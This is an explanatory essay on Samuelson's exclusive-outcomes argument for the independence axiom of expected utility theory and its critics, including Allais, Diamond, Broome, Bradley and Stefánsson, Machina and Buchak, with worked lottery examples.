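# Samuelson's exclusive-outcomes argument for the independence axiom and its critics

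## What did Samuelson argue, and what did he have to assume?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, where an agent knows the probabilities of each option's possible results. The theory follows from a few assumptions about preference, of which the independence axiom is the most criticized. In October 1952 the American economist Paul Samuelson defended that axiom in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* with a short argument, now called the exclusivity argument. Goods in a shopping basket can affect each other's value because the shopper takes all of them home, but a lottery pays only one of its prizes. Samuelson concluded that lottery prizes cannot complement each other as goods do, and that an agent should rank the prizes she might get in one event without regard to what she might have got in another. The French economist Maurice Allais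 disputed this from the start, and decision theorists still disagree about it.

### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. A prize may be a sum of money, a holiday or another lottery. An agent who maximizes expected utility gives each prize x a number u(x), its utility, and values a lottery at

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where p₁ is the probability of prize x₁, and so on. Each probability enters only as a multiplier, so the theory is linear in probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from a bad prize to a good one adds the same amount of value whatever else the lottery contains.

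The independence axiom concerns what happens when one mixes two lotteries with a third. If an agent prefers X to Y, then she must also prefer X with probability p and otherwise Z to Y with probability p and otherwise Z. Suppose she prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Now add a coin toss. On tails she gets $20 whatever she has chosen, and on heads she gets whichever of the two original options she picked. By independence she must still pick the $40. In overall probabilities, she must prefer

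- a 1/2 chance of $40 and a 1/2 chance of $20, to
- a 1/4 chance of $100, a 1/4 chance of nothing and a 1/2 chance of $20.

Such an agent could have utilities of 0, 4, 6 and 10 for $0, $20, $40 and $100. Without the coin toss she compares 6 with 5, and with it she compares 3 + 2 with 2.5 + 2. Her preference stays the same because the $20 adds 2 to both sides and the coin toss only halves the difference between them.

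So expected utility implies independence, but the converse matters more. Mongin's *The Allais Paradox* (2018) sets out the standard theorem that an agent's preferences fit the expected utility formula exactly when they rank all lotteries without cycles, satisfy a technical condition called continuity, and obey independence. Anyone who accepts the ranking and continuity conditions but rejects expected utility therefore has to give up independence.

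The example also relied on an easily missed assumption called reduction, which says that two gambles are equally good if they give the same overall probabilities of the same final prizes. Rewriting the two-stage gamble in overall probabilities depends on this assumption. Mongin observes that all the early followers of the theory accepted reduction, and that all of them except Samuelson built it into their mathematics, where readers have trouble seeing it as an assumption.

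### Shoes, air tickets and coins

Two goods are complements when the value of one depends on having the other. Fishburn and Wakker give the example of shoes in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. Up to a point, a stock of left shoes gains value as the number of right shoes grows. So nobody would impose independence on shopping baskets. A shopper with no left shoe may prefer an umbrella to a right shoe, then sensibly reverse that preference once she owns the left shoe.

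Samuelson claimed that chance removes the reason for such reversals, since a coin that lands heads cannot also land tails. As Selden (2013) paraphrases him in *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence*, he saw no reason why combining each of two equally good tickets with the same third ticket should "contaminate" the choice between them.

In the same coin toss, the agent chooses whether to get X or Y on heads, and she gets Z on tails. If the coin lands tails, she gets Z whichever she chose. If it lands heads, she gets X or Y and not Z. Her choice therefore matters only on heads, and there she already prefers X to Y. Mongin finds the same reasoning in the paper Samuelson read at a conference on risk in Paris in May 1952.

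The last step is delicate because it moves from a fact about the gamble to a claim about value. The choice matters only on heads, and from this Samuelson inferred that X on heads, with Z as the alternative that did not happen, compares with Y exactly as X compares with Y on their own. This conclusion is an instance of separability, the condition that what would happen in one state makes no difference to how an agent ranks results in another. To reach it, Samuelson had to assume that things affect each other's value only when someone has them together.

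An example from HET Website's *The Early Debates* shows the assumption at its most plausible. One travel agency gives away a ticket to Paris and another a ticket to London, and a traveller prefers Paris. Both agencies then change their offers to an 80% chance of the old ticket and a 20% chance of vouchers for London theatres. The vouchers give her no reason to switch to the London offer, even though they would go well with a trip there, because she would get them *instead of* the flight. A London ticket with vouchers attached would be a different prize, and independence leaves her free to rank that prize above Paris.

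### The history of the argument

Samuelson originated neither the axiom nor the argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), where they remarked that the alternatives in a lottery are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". Yet independence does not appear among their axioms, and its absence confused readers for years.

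Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in a note printed directly after Samuelson's paper. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had applied probability mixing to whole classes of equally good lotteries, rather than to single lotteries as one would expect. Fishburn and Wakker compare this to adding masses. One can add the masses of two objects only because swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Similarly, one can mix two classes of lotteries only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one leaves the value of the mixture unchanged, and that is already a form of independence. Experiments have established that such swaps make no difference for masses, but not for lotteries, so von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a substantive assumption through their notation without arguing for it.

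Norman Dalkey had recognized this in a 1949 memorandum for the RAND Corporation, where he also repeated the remark about exclusive alternatives. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and Marschak used the exclusivity argument in 1951. Samuelson later credited Marschak with pointing the axiom out to him. The belief that Samuelson invented it goes back at least to an editorial note in the October 1952 issue of *Econometrica*, and it has persisted. According to the HET Website, he proposed the axiom independently of Marschak, and Selden credits him with introducing it. He does seem to have coined the name "strong independence".

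Samuelson at first opposed the axiom. According to Moscati's *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (2016), he wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's system between mid-April and early May 1950, but by 1952 he was a resolute supporter of expected utility. In between, he exchanged letters with the statistician Leonard Savage. Samuelson showed Savage that nothing weaker than full independence would yield expected utility. Savage persuaded Samuelson that the theory was a sound norm, at first with a book-making argument, which relies on bets an agent is bound to lose. Fishburn and Wakker date the exclusivity argument to the summer of 1950 and report that Samuelson found it more convincing than the book-making argument. He wrote of "much brooding over the magic words".

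*Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), a web essay based on Moscati's research, instead attributes Samuelson's conversion to a single sentence in one of Savage's letters: if action II turns out at least as well as action I in every possible event, and better in some, then any sane person would prefer II. Both accounts can be true, since the exchange went on for some time. But Savage's sentence, at least on its natural reading, supports much less than independence.

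### Sure prizes and uncertain prizes

In the form that Selden takes from Samuelson, the axiom concerns two pairs of tickets. If A₁ is at least as good as B₁, and A₂ is at least as good as B₂, then a coin toss between A₁ and A₂ is at least as good as a coin toss between B₁ and B₂. Replacing both A₂ and B₂ with the same ticket Z gives the independence axiom. Conversely, applying independence twice, once for each side of the coin, gives Samuelson's version.

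Suppose first that all the tickets pay sure sums: A pays $50 on heads and $10 on tails, and B pays $40 on heads and $5 on tails. A pays more whichever way the coin lands, so anyone who likes money has reason to prefer it, without needing a theory about complementarity. This relation is called dominance. For lotteries described only by probabilities, the corresponding relation is stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some prize a higher chance. Allais accepted stochastic dominance. Mongin lists it as one of the three parts of Allais's abstract definition of rationality, along with a consistent ordering and the use of objective probabilities where these exist. On Mongin's reading of the letters, Samuelson held much the same view before 1950.

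Now suppose two gambles both pay $20 on tails. On heads, one pays a sure $40 and the other gives an even chance of $100 or nothing. Neither gamble dominates the other, because on heads the risky ticket could leave the agent $60 better off or $40 worse off than the sure one. The only argument for the gamble with the $40 is that she preferred the sure $40 when she considered the two tickets alone, and independence requires her to keep that ranking within the larger gamble. Dominance does not require this, and critics reject this part of the axiom.

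Savage's own system has a separate postulate for each idea. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) show in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that his postulate P3 is equivalent to dominance among outcomes that leave no uncertainty, while P2 is equivalent to a dominance condition for events that leave some uncertainty. Neither postulate implies the other, and there are well-studied models of choice that satisfy one and violate the other. They also note that the example in Savage's 1950 letter belongs under P3. If the letter did persuade Samuelson, it did so with a principle that Allais also accepted, and Samuelson still needed the exclusivity argument to reach independence.

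### What separability gives, and what it leaves out

Most decision theorists now use "the sure-thing principle" to mean P2, although Savage used the name more loosely. P2 is his counterpart to independence for events that need not have given probabilities. Under P2, a preference between two acts does not depend on the result they give in states where they both give the same one. Bets on a three-horse race, the setting that Fishburn and Wakker use, illustrate this.

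| Bet | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $2 | $0 | $9 |
| g | $2 | $3 | $6 |
| f′ | $8 | $0 | $9 |
| g′ | $8 | $3 | $6 |

Bets f and g both pay $2 if Horse 1 wins. Raising that payment to $8 in both bets turns them into f′ and g′. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

If the column headings are changed to bread, cheese and wine, and the numbers are quantities in a basket, the same condition on preferences becomes the assumption that the amount of bread has no influence on how a shopper trades cheese against wine. Economists know this as a condition of consumer theory that excludes complementarity. Samuelson had shown in his 1940 doctoral dissertation that it holds only when the value of a basket is a sum of separate values, one for each good. Fishburn and Wakker's first result is that the two conditions are mathematically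 identical whenever every column draws on the same set of possible entries.

The mathematics therefore gives no reason to accept for bets a condition that everyone rejects for baskets. Any reason has to come from what the columns represent. A ticket that pays a left shoe if Horse 1 wins and a right shoe if Horse 2 wins never yields a pair, whereas a basket can contain both shoes. Samuelson relied on this difference, which is real but has to justify the condition on its own.

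Their other result concerns how far separability reaches. Given a consistent ordering, continuity and at least three events that matter, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to valuing an act f by a sum

V₁(f₁) + V₂(f₂) + … + Vₙ(fₙ),

where f₁ is what the act pays in the first event and V₁ is the value of payments in that event. This is not yet expected utility, because the functions V₁, V₂ and so on may have nothing to do with each other. A bettor could value money by its square root if Horse 1 wins and in straight proportion if another horse wins. She would respect the sure-thing principle in every choice, and no single utility function weighted by probabilities would describe her.

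Reduction closes the gap. Suppose the n events are equally likely. Swapping the prizes of two events leaves the overall probabilities as they were, so by reduction it leaves the value as it was. If the act pays x in the first event and y in the second, then

V₁(x) + V₂(y) = V₁(y) + V₂(x), and so V₁(x) − V₂(x) = V₁(y) − V₂(y).

Since this holds for any two prizes, V₁ and V₂ differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison. The same is true for every other pair of events. If we write u for n times the common function, the sum becomes (1/n)u(f₁) + … + (1/n)u(fₙ), which is expected utility. Unequal chances can be handled by dividing the events more finely. For example, an 11% chance of a prize is that prize on 11 of 100 equally likely tickets. Continuity extends the result to probabilities that no number of equally likely tickets can match. Under reduction, the sure-thing principle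 and independence are therefore equivalent, though Fishburn and Wakker stress that the proof is less elementary than people once thought.

The exclusivity argument depends on reduction from the start but gives no reason to accept it. The argument supposes that both gambles pay Z on the same side of the coin, which the probabilities alone do not guarantee. One gamble could pay X on heads and Z on tails while the other pays Z on heads and Y on tails. The probabilities would be the same, but the gambles would not agree on either side of the coin, so the agent would have no shared outcome to set aside. Mongin criticizes both Samuelson and Savage for choosing an arrangement of states that happens to suit the argument. A defender can answer that under reduction every arrangement of the same probabilities is equally good, so he may use any of them. This answer works, but it makes reduction a premise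 that needs its own defence. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) went further and suggested that one could recast the whole quarrel between Allais and Savage as a dispute about reduction and transitivity.

### Milk, wine and gasoline

Samuelson's paper was part of a debate. The Econometric Society's (1952) contents list for that issue of its journal shows two contributions printed before it, one by Herman Wold with G. L. S. Shackle and Savage, and the other by Alan Manne and A. Charnes. Selden describes Wold's example of lottery tickets that entitle the holder to weekly quantities of milk and wine. The holder receives both goods together, and how much she enjoys one may well depend on how much she has of the other.

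Samuelson pointed out that essentially the same axioms work when each prize is a bundle of goods. A bundle's utility can reflect any interaction between the goods in it, such as milk and wine. Independence restricts only interaction between alternative bundles, of which the person will receive just one.

An example in Selden shows what the restriction forbids. An agent values a lottery by multiplying the average square root of her wine by the average square root of her milk. With the milk fixed she maximizes expected utility over wine, and likewise over milk with the wine fixed. She also respects stochastic dominance. She values an even chance of (1 wine, 1 milk) or (4, 0.25) at 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, and an even chance of (1, 2.56) or (2.25, 0.04) at 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125, so she is indifferent. Mixing each lottery half and half with the same small bundle, (0.25, 0.25), changes the values to 0.625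 and 0.6125. She now prefers the first, which violates independence. This happens because multiplying the two averages produces terms in which wine from one outcome multiplies milk from another. She values the wine she might win on heads more highly because of milk she could win only on tails, which is the kind of complementarity that Samuelson thought made no sense.

Manne and Charnes's title usefully pairs "Gasoline Blends" with "Probability Mixtures". The ingredients of a blend are in the tank together, so the blend can burn better or worse than the average of its parts. A lottery with an even chance of a gallon of one gasoline or a gallon of another delivers a single unmixed gallon. According to Mongin, Allais replied to Samuelson in Paris that this description applies after the draw, but the agent has to choose before it, when both outcomes are still possible.

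## If only one outcome occurs, can the others still affect its value?

Allais needed an example in which a prize the agent may never receive gives her a good reason to change her choice. He published one in 1953, with prizes in French francs, and decision theorists now call it the Allais paradox. Here is a version in dollars, with the probability of each result at the top of its column.

| Lottery | 1% | 10% | 89% |
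|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People choose first between lotteries 1 and 2, and then between 3 and 4. Many prefer 1 to 2 and also prefer 4 to 3, and no utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who prefers 1 to 2 must have

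u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1), and so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

If she also prefers 4 to 3, she must have

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), and so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other for any values of the three utilities. If reduction holds, independence is the assumption that fails. Lotteries 3 and 4 match lotteries 1 and 2, respectively, in the first two columns. The last column differs between the pairs but is the same for both lotteries within each pair, so independence implies that it should not affect the choice.

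Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, explain where the preferences come from. In the first pair, the agent can remove a 1% risk of getting nothing, and she values that more than a 10% chance of winning $5 million instead of $1 million. In the second pair, she can only cut the risk of nothing from 90% to 89%, which she values less.

### Allais's case for breaking the axiom

Mongin shows that Allais meant his paradox to address whether a rational person has to follow expected utility theory. Most textbooks instead present it as an experimental finding, and in five studies from 1968 to 1979, between 27% and 61% of subjects violated the theory. Allais had no need to refute the theory as a description of real behaviour, because hardly anyone except Milton Friedman wanted to defend it as one at the Paris conference of 12–17 May 1952. Samuelson himself called it "rather insignificant"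 for that purpose and defended it as a norm.

Allais argued that the axioms cannot settle the matter, because one can ask of each axiom whether a rational person has to obey it, and that his own abstract definition of rationality is too weak to yield expected utility. The only option left, he concluded, is to observe how people whom everyone regards as rational actually choose, and he offered his lotteries as such a test.

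Allais probably tried the two problems first on Savage, in a conversation on the fringes of the conference, and Savage made the choices the axiom forbids. Savage later corrected himself by assigning the prizes to 100 numbered tickets, much as in the table above. He ignored the 89 tickets on which the lotteries in each pair agree, saw that the two problems were then identical, and switched from lottery 4 to lottery 3. But ignoring those tickets is reasonable only if their prizes cannot affect the value of the other tickets, which Allais denied.

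Allais gave two reasons for the choices. One is certainty. Lottery 1 guarantees a fortune, and a prudent person may refuse to risk it, whereas lotteries 3 and 4 guarantee nothing and offer nearly the same chance of winning. The other reason is complementarity between chances. An 11% chance of $1 million means one thing in lottery 1, where the remaining 89% brings the same sum, and another in lottery 3, where the remaining 89% brings nothing. This contradicts Samuelson directly, and it also covers cases in which no option is safe. Georges Morlat, one of Allais's few allies in Paris, described such a case during the discussion of Samuelson's paper:

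| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| B | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| C | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| D | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Morlat reported that many reasonable people prefer A to B but D to C. Options C and D replace a 48% chance of 1,000 francs in A and B with a 48% chance of death, so independence forbids this pattern too. Doubling the risk of death from 1% to 2% seems serious, while raising it from 49% to 50% hardly seems to matter.

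Mongin thinks these reasons make the choices permissible but not obligatory. He adds that they carry more weight when a person applies them as a general rule that she still accepts after reflection. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested the effect of reflection in 1974 by giving subjects a written argument against the choices they had just made. Afterwards, 17 of 29 subjects chose as Allais would. A different group, asked to rate the arguments before choosing, tended to rate Allais's reasoning higher but then chose in line with expected utility. The samples were small and the results conflict, so the experiments do not show whether reflection leads people towards Allais's choices or towards expected utility.

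### A coin toss for one kidney

The economist Peter Diamond raised a different difficulty in 1967. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, present it as the case of a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. A doctor would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either of them. If outcomes record only who receives the kidney, her preference requires

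0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob) > u(Ann) and 0.5u(Ann) + 0.5u(Bob) > u(Bob).

An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so no utility function fits her preference.

In one respect this case is worse for Samuelson than the Allais lotteries. Allais's choices violate independence only where the axiom concerns uncertain prizes, because the first two columns of the table compare a sure $1 million with a gamble. The doctor's choice involves only sure prizes. Suppose she considers it equally good for Ann or Bob to have the kidney. Let A₁, A₂ and B₂ all be "Ann gets the kidney", and let B₁ be "Bob gets the kidney". Each A is at least as good as the matching B, so Samuelson's axiom implies that giving Ann the kidney however the coin lands is at least as good as letting the coin decide, but the doctor thinks it is better to let the coin decide.

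Mark Machina gave a stronger version in 1989, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben over Abbie, but most of all she wants to toss a coin to decide. Giving Ben the treat guarantees the better result, while the coin toss gives only an even chance of it, so her favourite option is stochastically dominated. Her preference violates dominance, which even Allais counted as part of rationality. Yet in *Risk*, a chapter of his lecture notes, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it absurd to say that a rational agent cannot value fairness. Anyone who agrees must either give up dominance or admit that "Ben gets the treat" leaves out something the mother cares about.

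Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, give an example of someone who values a chance at a prize he does not want. A father announces that he will give a spare watch to one of his two children. The other child does not want the watch but is outraged to have had no chance of it, and a coin toss satisfies him. This example counters the suggestion that the doctor values Bob's chance only because she values the kidney he might get.

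### Redescribing the outcomes

The philosopher John Broome defended Samuelson's reasoning in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He asked how something that never happens can "possibly affect the value of something that does happen", and he thought this gave at least a presumption in favour of separability. He answered the counterexamples by redescribing the outcomes to include whatever the agent has reason to care about. If Bob misses the kidney because the doctor simply chose Ann, that is a different outcome from missing it after a fair toss, and a worse one, because it includes unfairness.

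Stefánsson applies the same method to the Allais lotteries in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. An agent who takes lottery 2 and wins nothing knows that she could have had $1 million for certain. Her outcome is therefore "$0 and disappointment", while the losing outcome in lottery 4 remains $0. The first two columns no longer match across the two pairs, so independence no longer constrains her choices. Suppose her utilities are 0 for $0, 10 for $1 million, 12 for $5 million and −20 for $0 with disappointment. Lottery 1 is then worth 10 and lottery 2 is worth 9.9, while lottery 3 is worth 1.1 and lottery 4 is worth 1.2, so she maximizes expected utility by making Allais's choices, lotteries 1 and 4.

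This version relies on a feeling, and *Risk* describes a case without one. Someone near the end of her life faces Allais's choices. The draw will take place after her death, and the money will go to her children, who will never learn how they got it. Nobody will feel regret or disappointment, but she may still prefer lottery 1 to 2 and lottery 4 to 3. To reconcile these preferences with expected utility, a defender has to describe the losing outcome of lottery 2 as "$0 after turning down a safe fortune". This description is about how the outcome came about, so it is true even if nobody is alive to regret it.

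Such descriptions create a problem for expected utility theory, which they are meant to defend. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, an agent compares lotteries over all the outcomes that matter to her. For Machina's mother, these include "Abbie gets the treat without any use of chance" and "Ben gets the treat without any use of chance". A lottery between these two outcomes is a contradiction, so the mother can hardly be expected to rank it. But the proof that her preferences fit the expected utility formula assumes that she can rank it.

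Unlimited redescription also makes independence empty, because whenever an agent seems to violate the axiom, one can find some difference between the outcomes and say that she cares about it. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness would presumably count as such a difference, but the day of the week on which the coin landed would not.

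The limit gives the axiom content again, but applying the axiom now requires first deciding what a rational agent may care about. Allais's choices violate independence if it is irrational to mind losing after turning down a safe fortune, but not if it is rational. The axiom therefore cannot show that Allais's agent is irrational for caring about what she gave up. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies to Broome that standard decision theory assumes that a description captures everything relevant to the agent, and does not address whether that description is legitimate.

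Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, doubt that limits of this kind help. They ask for a worked-out theory of the added feature instead of a label. They find that developing the redescription through the existing formal theories of regret and disappointment can either preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both. Schwarz would instead keep the simple expected utility rule and build models that restrict the utility function, although he grants that changing the rule may be more convenient for some purposes.

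Stefánsson and Bradley object that redescription satisfies the principle in form only. The toss is fair to Bob because he could have won. If fairness is part of the outcome, then so is the fact that Bob could have won, and a result that never happened has affected the value of the one that did. Broome can answer that unfair treatment is an actual event. But to explain what was unfair about it, he has to mention the chance that Bob never had. Redescription can therefore protect the independence axiom, but it weakens Samuelson's reason for accepting the axiom.

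### Ethical actualism and separability

Bradley and Stefánsson also object that the argument itself conflates separability with ethical actualism, the view that only what actually happens matters. Samuelson's reason for accepting separability, that heads and tails cannot both occur, is an actualist one, but neither view implies the other.

Separability can hold without actualism. Suppose a doctor thinks that Bob has the better claim to the kidney, and puts its value at 6 if it goes to Bob and 4 if it goes to Ann. She counts what actually happens in full and what would have happened at half its value. The coin lands heads and Ann receives the kidney. The doctor values this at 4 + 3 = 7 if Bob would have received it on tails, and at 4 + 2 = 6 if Ann would have received it either way. So she is no actualist. Before the toss, however, she values any arrangement at three quarters of the sum of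 its two prizes:

| On heads | On tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | 6 |
| Ann | Bob | 7.5 |
| Bob | Ann | 7.5 |
| Bob | Bob | 9 |

Changing the heads prize from Ann to Bob adds 1.5 whatever the tails prize is, so her preferences are separable.

Actualism can also hold without separability. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes, and an agent who cares only about whether she gets it is about to open the left one. If she learns that the left box would yield the prize, her chance of getting it rises from 1/2 to 1. But if she has already learned that the right box would not yield it, she knows the prize is in the left box, and the same news adds nothing. Her beliefs thus make the value of what one box would yield depend on what the other would yield, even though she cares only about what actually happens.

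Actualism implies separability if two further assumptions hold. The first is centring, which says that if the coin lands heads, what would happen on heads is what does happen. The second is that facts carry no information about what would have happened otherwise. Bradley and Stefánsson grant that both assumptions seem to hold in Allais's and Diamond's cases. The terms of a lottery are known in advance, so an agent who sees the coin land heads learns nothing new about what would have happened on tails.

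For an ordinary coin toss the reasoning is short. Write V(X, Z) for the value of getting X when Z would have come up on the other side. The theory that Bradley and Stefánsson use, which they take from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, values a prospect at the average of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities. A toss between X and Z is then worth

½V(X, Z) + ½V(Z, X).

An actualist ignores the second item in each bracket, which leaves ½V(X) + ½V(Z). This is expected utility, which is separable. Diamond's doctor can use the same averaging rule and still prefer the toss, because she values "Bob gets it, but Ann would have got it if the coin had landed the other way" more than "Bob gets it, and would have got it either way".

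So the gap in Samuelson's argument matters little for the coin tosses he had in mind, provided one accepts the averaging rule. But that rule already weights the possible results in proportion to their probabilities, and the fact that prizes exclude one another does not by itself justify this weighting. Lara Buchak, for one, rejects such averaging and judges the lottery as a whole.

In their paper on chances, Stefánsson and Bradley prove a related result. Under Chance Neutrality, once someone knows whether a thing happened, how likely it had been should not matter to her. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, she should believe a proposition to the degree of its known chance. Given the standard axioms of probability and desirability, the two principles together entail that a lottery's value is linear in its probabilities. Someone who follows the Principal Principle but does not value lotteries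 linearly must therefore care about chances for their own sake. Their example is a mountaineer who does not want to die but thinks a climb without danger is hardly worth making.

### The belief condition and the two boxes

Bradley and Stefánsson also use the two boxes to make an argument about belief. In their framework an act is a bundle of conditionals, such as "X if this happens and Y if that happens". They prove that, given centring, an agent who maximizes expected utility over all such bundles must treat conditionals with incompatible "if" clauses as probabilistically independent. In the two-box case, "the left box would pay if I opened it" and "the right box would pay if I opened it" each have probability 1/2, so if they were independent, the probability that both are true would be 1/4. But there is only one prize, so the correct probability is zero. An agent who opens the left box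 and finds it empty should also conclude that the right one would have paid, so she does learn something about what would have happened from what actually happened. Bradley and Stefánsson infer that rationality cannot require agents to maximize expected utility.

A defender can reply that the problem need not be set up this way. If the states of the world are "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right", each choice is an ordinary bet with an even chance of winning, and expected utility theory handles it without any false belief about the boxes. Bradley and Stefánsson anticipate this kind of reply. They say that restricting the theory to fully described outcomes narrows their result without removing it, and that restricting it to problems where the value of what happened does not depend on what might have happened would exclude the cases of Allais and Diamond. The defender's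 reply works for the boxes, where the problem is the agent's beliefs, but not for the kidney, where the doctor knows all the probabilities and still cares whether Bob could have won.

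## Can a rational agent judge a lottery as a whole?

Diamond's doctor breaks independence because she values an outcome differently depending on what else might have happened. An agent can also break the axiom while giving every outcome a fixed value. To such an agent, winning $1 million is equally good whatever else she might have won, but how much a chance of $1 million adds to a lottery's value depends on the rest of the lottery. Mark Machina worked out the mathematics of such preferences in 1982, and Lara Buchak has since argued that people who have them can be rational.

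### A utility function for each lottery

In *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, Machina (1982) addressed a practical worry. Economists had built a large literature on expected utility, but experiments had shown that people systematically violate independence. He showed that the literature's basic concepts and results still apply without independence if preferences are smooth in the probabilities. This means that a small shift in the probabilities changes a lottery's value roughly in proportion to the shift.

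Take a lottery F and another lottery G with nearly the same probabilities. If V is the value the agent gives to a lottery, smoothness yields the approximation

V(G) − V(F) ≈ (g₁ − f₁)U(x₁; F) + … + (gₙ − fₙ)U(xₙ; F),

where f₁ and g₁ are the probabilities of prize x₁ in F and G, and so on. Machina calls U(x; F) the local utility function at F. When the agent chooses among lotteries close to F, she behaves like an expected utility maximizer with that utility function. Near a different lottery she may behave like one with another. Expected utility theory adds the requirement that the local utility function be the same everywhere.

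In *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, Machina (1985) describes the simplest formula that is not linear in the probabilities, one that contains their squares. Suppose an agent scores $0, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 1.15, and values a lottery at its average score plus half the square of her chance of winning anything. Allais's lotteries 1 to 4 are then worth 1.5, 1.495, 0.116 and 0.12 to her, so she prefers 1 to 2 and 4 to 3, as Allais did.

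The local utility functions show why this agent prefers lottery 1 to lottery 2 but lottery 4 to lottery 3. For her, the local utility of a winning prize is its score plus the lottery's total chance of winning anything. Her local utilities for nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 2 and 2.15 at lottery 1, and 0, 1.11 and 1.26 at lottery 3. Moving from lottery 1 to lottery 2 shifts 1% of probability from $1 million to nothing, a loss of about 0.02, and 10% from $1 million to $5 million, a gain of 0.015. Moving from lottery 3 to lottery 4 makes the same two shifts. The gain is still 0.015, but the loss falls to about 0.011, because a chance of winning matters less to her when she will probably win nothing.

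Machina compares lotteries that are far apart by following a path from one to the other and adding up the small steps. An agent respects stochastic dominance if and only if all her local utility functions increase with money. She dislikes every increase in spread that leaves the average unchanged if and only if those functions are all concave, meaning that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. These are theorems of expected utility theory, applied to many utility functions instead of one.

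So how much a person values one prize can depend on the other prizes in the lottery, even if the person has no cyclic preferences and never prefers less money to more. But Machina offered his theory as a description of behaviour, and preferences that meet these two conditions may still be unreasonable.

### Buchak's formula

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak presents a normative theory, starting with a gamble that has two outcomes. Its expected utility is the utility of the worse outcome plus p times the utility gained if the better outcome occurs, where p is the probability of the better outcome. Buchak replaces p with r(p), where r is the agent's risk function, which never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If an agent's utility is linear in money and r(p) = p², then r(0.5) = 0.25, so an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25 to her.

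With more outcomes, the agent orders them from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(q₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(qₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where q₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, q₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, the agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. The economist John Quiggin had published a formula of this kind in 1982 for probabilities that are given in advance. Buchak uses the agent's own probabilities and keeps them separate from the risk function, so that caution about a bad outcome does not turn into a belief that it is likely.

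In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) repeats the utilities and risk function she had used to reconstruct Allais's choices: u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1, u($5 million) = 2 and r(p) = p².

| Lottery | Calculation | REU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 4 | 0 + 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The agent prefers lottery 1 to 2 and lottery 4 to 3. The top prize has a utility of 2 here, but with this risk function any utility between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same preferences.

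### The interaction Samuelson denied

With the same numbers, one prize affects how much another contributes to the lottery's value, even though the two can never occur together. When the 10% column of Allais's table pays $5 million, the effect of raising the prize in the 1% column from nothing to $1 million depends on the 89% column. If the 89% column pays $1 million, the lottery's value rises from 0.9901 to 1.01, a gain of 0.0199. If it pays nothing, the value rises from 0.02 to 0.0221, a gain of 0.0021. Under expected utility, the gain would be 0.01 in both cases.

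The utility of $1 million is 1 throughout, but the effect of the improvement depends on the rest of the lottery. If the 89% column pays $1 million, the improvement removes the only chance of getting nothing and raises the chance of at least $1 million from 99% to 100%. If that column pays nothing, the same improvement raises the chance from 10% to 11%. An agent with r(p) = p² values the first increase more than nine times as much as the second.

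Ahmed's *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of the same name, gives a smaller example. Someone with this risk function who values each extra dollar equally turns down an even chance of winning or losing $1. She would accept if the loss were reduced by 67 cents, but if only the win were changed, it would have to increase by $2.

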